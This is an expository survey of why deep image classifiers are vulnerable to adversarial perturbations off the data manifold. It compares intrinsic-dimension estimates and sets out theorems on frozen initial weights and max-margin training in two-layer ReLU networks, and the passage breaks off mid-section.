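# Off-manifold adversarial robustness in deep networks and the effects of initialisation and regularisation

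## Perturbations along and away from the data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained neural network give the wrong answer. The usual example is an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly, but mislabels it after someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to such changes, and researchers usually express it as the size of the smallest change that causes a wrong answer.

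Part of the weakness seems to come from the shape of the data. Images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and a short step out of that region is often enough to fool a network. One explanation is that the network's weights start at random values and training leaves them unchanged in these outward directions, because the training data carry no information about them. Another is that training itself produces the weakness. Starting from smaller weights should help a good deal if the first explanation is right, but there is less reason to expect that if the second is.

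### The size of a perturbation

The size of a perturbation is usually measured by its L2 norm or its L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. Changing every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a perturbation with L-infinity norm 0.1 and L2 norm 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. On a colour image of 320 × 320 pixels, the same L-infinity norm allows an L2 norm of up to about 55, so L-infinity figures for images of different resolutions are hard to compare.

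Researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find perturbations. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran a typical version, which looks for the change that most increases the training loss while moving no pixel by more than 0.3. The search takes up to 40 gradient steps, returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it, and stops as soon as the predicted label changes. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, since a better search might have succeeded.

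### Splitting a perturbation in two

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines a manifold of dimension $r$ as a smooth surface on which $r$ coordinates are enough to describe the neighbourhood of any point. It defines the tangent space at a point as the flat $r$-dimensional space that touches the surface there and approximates it nearby. The data manifold is the surface on or near which the data lie. If inputs have $d$ dimensions, the remaining $\ell = d - r$ dimensions point off the data manifold, and $\ell$ is called the dimension gap.

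If $P$ is the matrix that projects orthogonally onto the tangent space, any perturbation $\delta$ splits into an on-manifold part $P\delta$ and an off-manifold part $(I-P)\delta$. These parts are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $\delta$. If the manifold is a flat subspace, as in most of the theory, the same split applies at every point and to perturbations of any size. On a curved manifold it works only for small perturbations, because the surface bends away from its tangent space.

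Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, give a two-dimensional example. Seven data points are equally spaced on the line $y = x$, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Here $d = 2$, $r = 1$ and $\ell = 1$. The perturbation (0.3, −0.1) is the sum of (0.1, 0.1), which is parallel to the line, and (0.2, −0.2), which is perpendicular to it. Melamed et al. trained a small network on the seven points and plotted its decision boundary, the curve on which the output changes sign. The network classified all seven points correctly, but a fairly short step off the line was enough to cross the boundary.

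Errors of this kind are especially unwanted, as the seven points show. Neighbours are about 0.47 apart. Moving a point 0.3 along the line can bring it within 0.17 of its neighbour, and if that neighbour belongs to the other class, a changed answer is at least understandable. Moving it 0.3 at right angles to the line increases its distance to the neighbour from 0.47 to 0.56 and, by Pythagoras, also increases its distance to every other point on the line. The input is then no closer to any example of another class, so the data give no reason to change the label.

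Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, call on-manifold attacks natural and off-manifold attacks unnatural. A natural attack on a handwritten 5 moves the image towards the boundary that human readers draw between 5s and 3s, and may well fool them too. Their unnatural attack makes minor changes to the background pixels, so that the network reads a 3 although a person still reads a 5. Stutz and colleagues define on-manifold adversarial perturbations more strictly, counting only those that leave the true label the most probable one. They found that the errors meeting this definition are essentially failures to generalise, which test accuracy also measures.

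They also checked where ordinary, unrestricted attacks end up. On a synthetic set of letters whose manifold they knew by construction, they projected each attacked image back onto the manifold and nearly always recovered the original, so the attack had moved almost perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the span of its 50 nearest neighbours. Some of this is expected from the dimensions alone, since a random direction in 784 dimensions has about 97% of its length outside any given 50-dimensional subspace. The results show that ordinary attacks are off-manifold attacks, but not whether a network is more sensitive to off-manifold directions than to on-manifold ones.

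### How many dimensions image data have

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the linear directions along which a data set varies most, in descending order. Melamed and colleagues applied it to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. They found that 90% of the variance is accounted for by 86 of the 784 directions in MNIST and 98 of the 3,072 in CIFAR-10.

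Other methods estimate the dimension locally. In $r$ dimensions the number of data points within a distance $R$ of a given point grows like $R^r$: doubling the radius takes in twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a plane. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, turned this around and inferred $r$ from the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ between a point and its $k$ nearest neighbours:

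$$\hat r = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

Averaged over each data set (by averaging the inverses), this estimate was 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on $k$. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, it was 26 to 43. Higher resolution barely raises the estimate. When Haldar and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches from 320 to 64 pixels a side, $d$ fell from 307,200 to 12,288, but the nearest-neighbour estimate fell only from 22.8 to 20.9. The gap between $d$ and the estimate therefore shrank by almost as much as $d$ did.

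PCA gives higher dimension estimates than local methods because it measures the size of the flat subspace needed to contain the entire data set, whereas a local method counts the directions in which the data can move from a given point. A curved surface can have few such directions and still bend through many flat dimensions. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example, the one-dimensional curve $(\sin t, \sin 2t, \dots, \sin 100t)$. The nearest-neighbour method correctly estimates its dimension as one, while a probabilistic form of PCA estimates 98.

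The local figures are less reliable than they look, because with a limited sample in many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are not very near and the estimate comes out too low. Pope and colleagues tested their method on generated images with at most 10 degrees of freedom and got about 10. Stanczuk and colleagues tested the same method on synthetic images with exactly 100 and got between 34 and 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the model's corrections point straight back towards it, so counting the independent directions among them gives $\ell$, and $d - \ell$ gives $r$. On the synthetic images with 100 dimensions, this method gave 100 and 98. On MNIST, its estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, which is above the PCA figure.

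Later assessments of diffusion-based estimates are mixed. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, proved a related estimator correct under realistic assumptions, while *Energy Matching* (2025) cautions that such estimates become unreliable at the manifold, where diffusion models do not learn the correction. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, combined neighbour distances with the angles between neighbours and corrected both against simulated data. Their estimate for MNIST fell between the earlier ones.

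| Method | MNIST ($d$ = 784) | CIFAR-10 ($d$ = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, 90% of variance (Melamed and colleagues) | 86 | 98 |
| PCA, 95% of variance (Melamed and colleagues) | 153 | 216 |
| Nearest neighbours (Pope and colleagues) | 7–13 | 13–26 |
| PCA on small neighbourhoods (Haldar and colleagues) | 38 | 9 |
| Distances and angles, two classes each (Huang and colleagues) | 14–20 | 16–34 |
| Diffusion model, by digit (Stanczuk and colleagues) | 66–152 | – |

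The methods differ on which data set has more dimensions, but every estimate in the table is far below the number of input dimensions. If the MNIST manifold has 152 dimensions, 632 of the 784 input directions still point off it.

The explanation from random initial weights depends on the dimension of the flat subspace containing the data, rather than that of the manifold. Plain gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only along linear combinations of the training inputs, so a direction stays untrained only if no training image has a component along it, however thin and curved the manifold is. The 698 directions left out of the 90% figure for MNIST contain the other tenth of the variance, so not all of them meet this condition.

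### Ways of measuring off-manifold robustness

The most direct test is a PGD attack restricted to directions orthogonal to the data. This requires knowing the orthogonal subspace exactly, so Melamed and colleagues first projected MNIST onto 32 principal directions. They then attacked 200 random points within the data subspace, within its orthogonal complement, and without restriction, and recorded the perturbation length each point needed. Haldar and colleagues, working with simulated data, instead raised the attack strength until accuracy fell to 10%. This measures the strength needed to fool the network on nearly all points, which can differ a lot from the perturbation length a typical point needs.

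A cheaper test takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input and projects it off the manifold. The result is the off-manifold gradient, $(I-P)\nabla f(x)$. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, extend this to curved manifolds by using the tangent space at each point. Their measure is a ratio: the mean squared change in output under off-manifold noise, divided by the same quantity under noise in all directions. For very small noise they prove it equal to

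$$\frac{\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

A gradient with no preferred direction would have a ratio of about $\ell/d$, which is 0.89 for MNIST if $r = 86$, so even a high ratio need not mean that the network is more sensitive in off-manifold directions than in others. The ratio also compares sensitivity only within a network, so a network that is equally fragile in every direction has the same ratio as one that is equally robust in every direction.

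When no formula for the manifold exists, a generative model can approximate it. Stutz and colleagues trained, for each class, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns codes back into images. They attacked the code instead of the pixels, so every image the attack produced lay on the learned manifold. But the decoder's mistakes become part of that manifold, and on photographs of faces the decoder's quality clearly limited the results.

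### Distance to the boundary

Gradients are easy to compute, and it is tempting to read a large one as fragility. On its own the size of a gradient says little. For a two-class network whose answer is the sign of $f(x)$, a short step changes the output to roughly $f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$. The shortest step in L2 that brings this to zero has length

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

the output divided by the gradient norm. For the distance in off-manifold directions, the off-manifold gradient takes the place of the full one.

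Suppose the data lie on a line and the network computes $f = u + 4v$, where $u$ is the position along the line and $v$ is the distance off it. At the data point $u = 1$, $v = 0$, the output is 1 and the off-manifold gradient is 4, so the decision boundary $f = 0$ is 0.25 away in the off-manifold direction and 1 away along the line. Halving all the outputs reduces the output at this point to 0.5 and the off-manifold gradient to 2, but the boundary is still 0.25 away in the off-manifold direction.

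In practice, training constantly changes the scale of a network's output. The logistic loss, a standard loss for two-class problems, never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training point correctly can still lower the loss by enlarging its outputs. As it does, its margin, the smallest correctly signed output over the training set, keeps growing, and its gradients tend to grow too, even if the decision boundary has stopped moving. A remedy that shrinks all the weights has the opposite effect, so it will seem to help when judged by gradient size, whether or not it moves the boundary.

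The ratio is also an estimate. The networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so the ratio is exact only if no neuron switches on the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues make the same caveat about gradients, and separately prove that small adversarial perturbations exist in their two-layer networks.

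### Initialisation, weight decay and lazy training

Initialisation sets the weights before training begins, usually by drawing them at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\beta$, the initialisation scale. The standard choice in the two-layer theory is $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$, which is 1/28 (about 0.036) for MNIST and gives each first-layer weight vector a length of about 1. Training then adjusts the part of each vector in the span of the training inputs. The part orthogonal to all of those inputs, the untrained component, keeps its initial value under plain gradient descent.

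Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each training step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Under plain gradient descent this is the same as adding an L2 penalty, $\tfrac12\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$ the factor is 0.9999, so an untrained component of the weights shrinks to 37% of its initial value after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000. In the trained directions, the gradient of the data loss counteracts the decay.

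In lazy training, the weights barely move from their initial values. This typically happens in networks with large initial weights or very wide layers, where tiny adjustments to many weights are enough to fit the data. In the opposite case, feature learning, the weights move far enough to be shaped by the data. Haldar and colleagues list lazy training among the assumptions that separate the setting of Melamed and her coauthors from their own. On perfectly flat data, plain gradient descent leaves the untrained component unchanged however far the other weights move, so that component does not depend on lazy training.

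## The view that the weakness is left over from random initial weights

Networks are easy to fool even before training, when their weights are still random. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower from input to output. In most such networks, most inputs $x$ have an adversarial perturbation of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For MNIST, this is 1/28 of the image's norm. A single random linear unit with output $w\cdot x$ shows why. The distance from $x$ to the unit's decision boundary is the length of the component of $x$ along $w$, which is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ for a random $w$. Later theorems dropped the restriction on layer widths, and Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric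 Inequalities*, extended the result to random convolutional networks.

These theorems don't apply directly to trained networks, because training changes the weights. Melamed and colleagues extended the argument to trained networks for data that lie exactly in a linear subspace. In that case, training leaves the weight components perpendicular to the subspace at their random initial values, so off the data manifold the trained network behaves much like a random one and is similarly fragile.

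The underlying observation appeared earlier in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017), which showed that a linear network learns each input direction at a rate proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. In directions with zero variance, the weights keep their initial values however long training runs. Advani and Saxe called these directions a frozen subspace and were interested in its effect on test error, not in adversarial attacks.

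He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, applied the idea to inputs that leave the data subspace. Their simplest case is linear regression, with one weight for each coordinate within the subspace and one for each coordinate orthogonal to it. The orthogonal coordinates are zero in every training input, so their weights have no effect on the loss, and gradient descent leaves them at their initial values. These weights are the model's off-manifold gradient, which is therefore random. He, Tsai and Ward also showed that ReLU networks have a similar sensitivity to "untrainable" initial weights, and Melamed and colleagues worked out how large the effect is in a two-layer classifier.

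### Why part of each weight vector never changes

The network has $m$ neurons in its one hidden layer, and its output is

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m c_i \max(w_i\cdot x,\, 0).$$

The entries of the first-layer weight vectors $w_i$ start as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\beta$. Each second-layer weight $c_i$ is set at random to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ and stays fixed. Full-batch or stochastic gradient descent adjusts only the $w_i$ to reduce the logistic loss on training points $x_j$ with labels $y_j = \pm1$. All the inputs lie exactly on an $r$-dimensional linear subspace. The setup does not restrict the number of points, their arrangement, their labels or the length of training.

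The gradient of the loss with respect to one weight vector is

$$-\sum_j \frac{y_j\, c_i\, \mathbf 1[w_i\cdot x_j > 0]}{1+e^{\,y_jN(x_j)}}\; x_j .$$

The fraction in front of $x_j$ is a single number that depends on the label, whether the neuron is active (its input is positive) and how well the network already classifies the point. Each update to $w_i$ is therefore a sum of multiples of training inputs, so it lies in their span. $P$ projects onto the data subspace, so $(I-P)x_j = 0$ for every $j$ and the update has no off-manifold part. This holds at every step, whatever the current weights, so training does not change the untrained component $\hat w_i = (I-P)w_i$.

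In the two-dimensional example of points on the line $y = x$, suppose a weight vector starts at (0.9, 0.1). This is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which is parallel to the line, and (0.4, −0.4), which is perpendicular to it. Every training input is a multiple of (1, 1), so training can only add multiples of (1, 1) to the weight vector. If training changes the parallel part to (2, 2), the weight vector becomes (2.4, 1.6), and its perpendicular part is still (0.4, −0.4).

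The proof relies on the data being flat, but it doesn't need the second layer to be fixed. Training the $c_i$ would change the numbers that multiply the vectors $x_j$ without changing their directions. The choice of optimiser does matter, because Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each coordinate of the update separately, which generally moves the update out of the span of the inputs.

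The untrained components are also independent of everything the network learns. Because $\hat w_i\cdot x_j = 0$, they don't affect the outputs at the training points or any update. Two training runs that start with the same on-manifold weights but different off-manifold weights therefore have the same loss at every step, and the trained networks differ only off the subspace. So after training the $\hat w_i$ are still independent normal vectors in $\ell$ dimensions, as they were at the start, and standard results about random vectors apply to them.

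### The size of the off-manifold gradient

At a point $x_0$ on the subspace, the gradient of the output is the sum of $c_iw_i$ over the active neurons. Its off-manifold part is the same sum with $\hat w_i$ in place of $w_i$. If a fraction $a$ of the $m$ neurons is active, this is a sum of $am$ independent random vectors, each scaled by $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Each of the sum's $\ell$ coordinates has variance $a\beta^2$, so its length is typically about $\beta\sqrt{a\ell}$, regardless of the width $m$.

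Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is rarely far from this value. At the standard scale $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$ they give the lower bound

$$\|(I-P)\nabla N(x_0)\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{a\ell}{2d}},$$

and at any scale the upper bound

$$\|(I-P)\nabla N(x_0)\| \le \beta\sqrt{2a\ell}.$$

Each bound fails with probability at most $e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random initial weights. At the standard scale they are a factor of two apart.

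For MNIST projected onto 32 principal directions, $d = 784$, $r = 32$ and $\ell = 752$. If half of the neurons are active, the off-manifold gradient is between about 0.49 and 0.98, with a typical value of 0.69, and each bound fails with probability $e^{-47}$. For a point with output 1, dividing the output by the typical gradient puts the decision boundary about 1.4 away, whereas the longest possible image with pixels between 0 and 1 has length 28.

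The upper bound suggests a remedy, which is to initialise the weights at a smaller scale. With $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt2)$, about 40 times smaller than the standard scale, the off-manifold gradient in this example is at most about 0.025. The estimated distance for an output of 1 is then at least 40, which is more than the length of any image vector. Weight decay has a similar effect in theory.

A small gradient at $x_0$ does not rule out a nearby boundary, because the gradient could grow along the way, but for this network a cruder bound covers the whole path. An off-manifold step $z$ changes the input of neuron $i$ by $\hat w_i\cdot z$, and a ReLU never enlarges a change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the output therefore changes by at most the length of $\hat Wz$, where $\hat W$ is the matrix whose rows are the $\hat w_i$. This random matrix stretches vectors by at most about $\beta(\sqrt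 m+\sqrt\ell)$. For an output of 1, with 1,000 neurons and the other numbers as before, the boundary is at least about 0.5 away at the standard scale and at least about 19 away at the smaller one. So in this setting, smaller initial weights move the boundary farther away, provided that training brings the outputs to the same size.

The weakness also becomes less serious as the output grows. The untrained components stay fixed, so the off-manifold gradient can change only through the fraction of active neurons, while the outputs at correctly classified points tend to grow during training. At an output of 10, the estimated boundary is 14 away, which is half the length of the longest possible image and too far to count as a small perturbation. On this account, a network with a fixed second layer should become more robust off the manifold as training continues. The improvement should be slow,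 because at an output of 10 a training point contributes less than a ten-thousandth as much to the gradient of the loss as it did at an output of zero.

Melamed and colleagues use this slowdown to argue that the perturbations stay small. They estimate that after any number of steps polynomial in $d$, the margin is at most of order $\log^2 d$, whereas the input's length grows like $\sqrt d$. The argument applies to very large $d$. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt d$ does not overtake $\log^2 d$ until $d$ is about 5,500. For MNIST, $d = 784$, so $\sqrt d$ is 28 and $\log^2 d$ is 44. The argument then depends on training stopping long before the outputs get that large, which it normally does.

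If the second layer is also trained, the gradient calculation still works, but with the sum of $c_i^2$ over the active neurons in place of $a$. If training enlarges the second-layer weights, the off-manifold gradient grows with them, even though the untrained components have not changed. The direction of the weakness would still come from initialisation, but its size would be partly learned. This weakens the prediction that robustness improves with training, because the outputs and the off-manifold gradient can grow together.

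In earlier empirical work, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) observed decision boundaries lying very close to the image manifold, with large gradients roughly perpendicular to it. They argued that networks develop these gradients during training because using the perpendicular directions makes it easier to place the boundary correctly. The two-layer theorem, by contrast, does not require the gradients to develop during training. A network trained on random labels would have off-manifold gradients within the same bounds if the same fraction of its neurons were active.

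### One direction that changes every label

Melamed and colleagues also prove directly that small perturbations exist, without relying on the gradient. Their perturbation is a multiple of one fixed vector,

$$v = \sum_{c_i<0}\hat w_i \;-\; \sum_{c_i>0}\hat w_i .$$

The vector $v$ is the sum of the untrained components of all the neurons that lower the output, minus the sum for all the neurons that raise it. It does not depend on the input. At any point on the subspace where some active neuron pushes the output toward the opposite sign, a long enough step along $v$ turns a positive output negative, and a long enough step in the opposite direction turns a negative output positive.

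Suppose that the output at $x_0$ is positive, and move to $x_0+\alpha v$ with $\alpha > 0$. The input of a neuron with negative $c_i$ changes by

$$\alpha\,\hat w_i\cdot v = \alpha\|\hat w_i\|^2 + \text{cross terms with the other neurons}.$$

The squared length $\|\hat w_i\|^2$ is about $\ell/d$. The cross terms are inner products of independent random vectors, which are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so their sum is of order $\sqrt{\ell m}/d$. If $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, the first term outweighs this sum and the neuron's input rises. For a neuron with positive $c_i$, the first term is negative and the input falls.

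So no neuron that raises the output becomes more active, and every active neuron that lowers it gets stronger. The proof counts only this second group. If there are $k$ of them, they reduce the output by at least $k\alpha\ell/(4d\sqrt m)$. Melamed and colleagues choose $\alpha$ to make this twice the original output, so the new output is at least as far below zero as the old one was above it. The length of the perturbation is then at most

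$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac mk\,\sqrt{\frac d\ell}.$$

The proof uses $v$ because the argument fails with the gradient, which contains only the neurons that are active at $x_0$. For an inactive neuron, a step along the gradient produces only cross terms of random sign, so the step could switch on neurons that push the output back up. The vector $v$ also includes the inactive neurons, and pushes those with positive $c_i$ further below zero. The cosine of the angle between $v$ and the off-manifold direction of steepest descent is still about $\sqrt a$, so the angle is about 45 degrees when half of the neurons are active. Unlike the gradient, which varies from point to point as different neurons become active, $v$ stays the same.

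The length bound is proportional to the output, so the points that the network classifies most confidently have the weakest guarantee. The bound depends on dimension through the factor $\sqrt{d/\ell}$, which is 10 when one direction in a hundred points off the manifold, 1.4 when half of them do, and 1.02 in the MNIST example. Once most directions are off-manifold, adding more barely shortens the perturbation. However, its length relative to the input keeps falling as $d$ grows if every coordinate has a typical size of about 1. Haldar and colleagues compared this rate with the one in their own theory, which rests on different assumptions, and found that their rate is similar in one case and gives shorter perturbations in others.

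The constants are too large for the bound to be informative on MNIST. If half of the neurons have negative $c_i$ and half of those are active, $m/k$ is 4 and the bound is about 46 times the output. For an output of 1, the bound is larger than the norm of any MNIST image, while the gradient estimate was 1.4. The theorem establishes how the perturbation scales, but the gradient estimates its size better.

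### How narrow the network has to be

The cross terms must stay small for every neuron at once, which is why the theorem carries a condition on the width:

$$\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d).$$

At $d = 784$ and $\ell = 752$, the theorem covers networks with at most three hidden neurons, because three require $\ell$ to be at least 567 and four require at least 906. Even for these networks, the guaranteed probability of success is only about 82%, because the failure probability includes a term $5/\sqrt d$. A network this small may also have no active neuron that opposes its output, in which case the bound is infinite. With purely random weights, this happens about two times in three at a given point with non-zero output. At ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, the condition allows about 200 neurons, which is still few for inputs of that size.

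Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, which seems right. The proof requires every neuron's input to move in the intended direction. With 1,000 neurons in the MNIST example, the cross terms would be about as large as $\|\hat w_i\|^2$, so many neurons would move the wrong way. But the output could still change sign, since it depends only on the sum over neurons. The gradient bounds hold at any width and do not suggest that the weakness fades in wide networks.

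Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, proved a partial result for wide networks, which the earlier condition excludes. They studied the same flat data and two-layer design, but replaced the ReLU with a smooth function whose slope never falls below a fixed positive value. They showed that if the width is at least proportional to $\ell$ and $\ell$ is a constant fraction of $d$, the off-manifold gradient hardly changes over steps much shorter than $\sqrt\ell$. When the output is moderate, following the gradient therefore lowers it at a nearly constant rate, and it reaches zero close to where the gradient estimate puts the boundary. They did not extend the result to wide ReLU networks because they could not bound how many neurons switch on or off along the way without further assumptions about the data.

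This guarantee, too, is useful only in very large dimensions. With $\ell = 752$, 1,000 neurons, a smoothness constant of 1 and a failure probability of 1%, the bound allows the gradient to change by about 2.6 over a step of length 1, while the gradient itself is no larger than about 1 if the slope is at most 1. At the size of MNIST, neither theorem proves that a realistically wide network has a small off-manifold perturbation. The argument that it has one depends on the gradient bounds and on the assumption that the gradient does not change too much before the boundary.

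### What the theory leaves open

Melamed and colleagues leave the extension to curved manifolds as an open problem, asking what conditions on the manifold, the data and the network guarantee a small adversarial perturbation orthogonal to the tangent space. The frozen-weight argument does not carry over by itself, because training points on a curved manifold can span the whole input space. Enough points on the curve $(\sin t, \sin 2t, \dots, \sin 100t)$, for instance, would let training change the weights in all 100 directions. A proof for such data would need another source of off-manifold gradients, or would have to show that training changes the weights too little in those directions to matter.

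They also leave deeper networks to future work, although their experiments with three and five layers show similar effects. In a deeper network the first-layer weights still have an untrained component, but its effect on the output passes through layers that training does change, so it can no longer be written as a simple sum of random vectors. Convolutional networks raise a different problem because their first-layer weights act on small patches of an image, and the patches may vary in every direction even when the whole images do not.

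The last gap is that all of these results use the L2 norm. Melamed and colleagues list the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the L-infinity norm (the largest absolute change) as open. An L2 perturbation of length 1.4, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, changes each by 0.05. The untrained components are random and should be spread fairly widely over the pixels, so networks of this kind are probably not robust in the L-infinity norm, but the theorems do not cover it.

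## The view that the network learns the weakness from the data

Several theorems about two-layer ReLU networks show that the weakness can remain after training has made the random initial weights negligible, which should not happen if those weights are its only cause. The theorems cover data that a robust network could classify, and show that training tends towards a fragile network instead.

### The max-margin solution

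Because larger outputs keep lowering the logistic loss once every training point is classified correctly, the weights grow without limit, and what matters is the direction they settle into. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out this direction, and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, applied their result to robustness. Suppose training follows gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and at some point classifies all the training points correctly with a low enough loss. The direction of the weights then converges to a stationary point of

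$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_jN(x_j)\ge 1 \text{ for every } j,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases. This is the max-margin problem, which asks for the smallest weights that give every training point a correctly signed output of at least 1. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be one.

At a stationary point, every first-layer weight vector has the form

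$$w_i = c_i\sum_j \lambda_j\,y_j\,\mathbf 1[\text{neuron } i \text{ is active at } x_j]\;x_j,\qquad \lambda_j\ge0,$$

which is a combination of training inputs. The initial weights have dropped out, so any fragility left at this point comes from the data and the training objective.

For a linear classifier, maximising the margin also maximises the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. This is not true for a network with a hidden layer, as Vardi and colleagues show with a small example. Place $d$ training points on the coordinate axes, one per axis, each at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Half have label +1 and half −1, and the network has one neuron per point. In a robust design, the neuron for $x_j$ has weight vector $2x_j/d$ and bias −1, so its input is 1 at its own point and −1 at all the others. A second design uses the weight vector $x_j/d$ and no bias,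 so the input is 1 at the neuron's own point and 0 at the others. Both networks output the correct +1 or −1 at every training point. For $d = 784$, the squared weights and biases add up to 1,572 in the robust design and 785 in the second, so the max-margin objective favours the second.

In the less robust design, though, all the other neurons are at their thresholds. A short step from a positive point towards all 392 negative points at once switches on all 392 opposing neurons. Each contributes very little, but together they bring the output to zero after a step of length 1.4, and to −1 after 2.8. In the robust design, no step shorter than 14 changes the label.

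Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point is fragile in this way if the training points have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. If there are $n$ training points and the smaller class makes up a fraction $\rho$ of them, a perturbation of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}/\rho$ changes the network's prediction on every one. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_j y_jx_j$, subtracted from positive points and added to negative ones. The bound doesn't depend on the network's width or initial weights, but the theorem covers at most 261 training points at $d = 784$, even if they are exactly orthogonal.

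The effect seems to extend well beyond that limit. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with as many as $d^{1.5}$ randomly labelled points in up to 1,000 dimensions. A perturbation along one direction, with length far below $\sqrt d$, still changed the labels of at least 92% of the points. That length was almost the same for networks of 100 and 8,000 neurons. They raised the step size during training and continued until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far beyond where ordinary training stops.

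In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to new test points and much larger training sets. Their data form $k$ clusters, whose centres $\mu_q$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. A network with one neuron per cluster can be robust on such data, so that changing its answer at a typical point takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$. For a network at a stationary point of the max-margin problem, a perturbation with length of order $\sqrt{d/k}/\rho$ is enough to change the answer, where $\rho$ is now the fraction of clusters in the smaller class.

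A linear classifier with weight vector $\sum_q y_q\mu_q/d$ illustrates the weakness. Its output at a typical point is of order 1, but its gradient has a component from every cluster and a norm of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the boundary is only about $\sqrt{d/k}$ away. The max-margin ReLU network is likewise sensitive to all $k$ cluster directions at every point, whereas the robust network is sensitive only to the direction of the point's own cluster. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses gradient descent directly and similarly finds that it converges to a network that tolerates perturbations only about $1/\sqrt k$ times as long as the best network could.

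The conditions, like those of the theorems about untrained weights, are hard to meet at realistic sizes. The theorem of Frei and colleagues allows two clusters at $d = 784$ and about 300 at ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, if the centres are exactly orthogonal and the clusters have radius about 1. With two clusters, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is about 20, which is not a small perturbation for an MNIST image.

The perturbations in these theorems are also combinations of training inputs or cluster centres, so they stay within the span of the data. The theorems show that training can produce fragility, but they don't explain why ordinary attacks leave the data manifold.

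### Clusters shifted off the subspace

Haldar and colleagues adapted the argument to off-manifold attacks by using data that are not quite flat. Each point starts as a signal in $r$ dimensions, the sum of a cluster centre of length $\sqrt r$ and a small deviation. A distance-preserving map places the signal in an $r$-dimensional subspace of the input space. Every point in cluster $q$ then receives the same random shift $\zeta_q$, whose $d$ coordinates are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\tau$, and each point also receives its own small noise $\omega_j$. The data therefore lie near $k$ parallel flat sheets. The on-manifold directions are parallel to these sheets, and $P$ projects onto them.

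Applying $I-P$ to the formula for the weights removes the signal and leaves

$$(I-P)w_i = c_i\sum_j \lambda_j\,y_j\,\mathbf 1[\text{neuron } i \text{ is active at } x_j]\;(I-P)(\zeta_{q(j)}+\omega_j),$$

where $q(j)$ is the cluster of point $j$. On perfectly flat data the right-hand side is zero. Here it is a sum of shifts weighted by their labels, so the network has learned off-manifold weights from the data.

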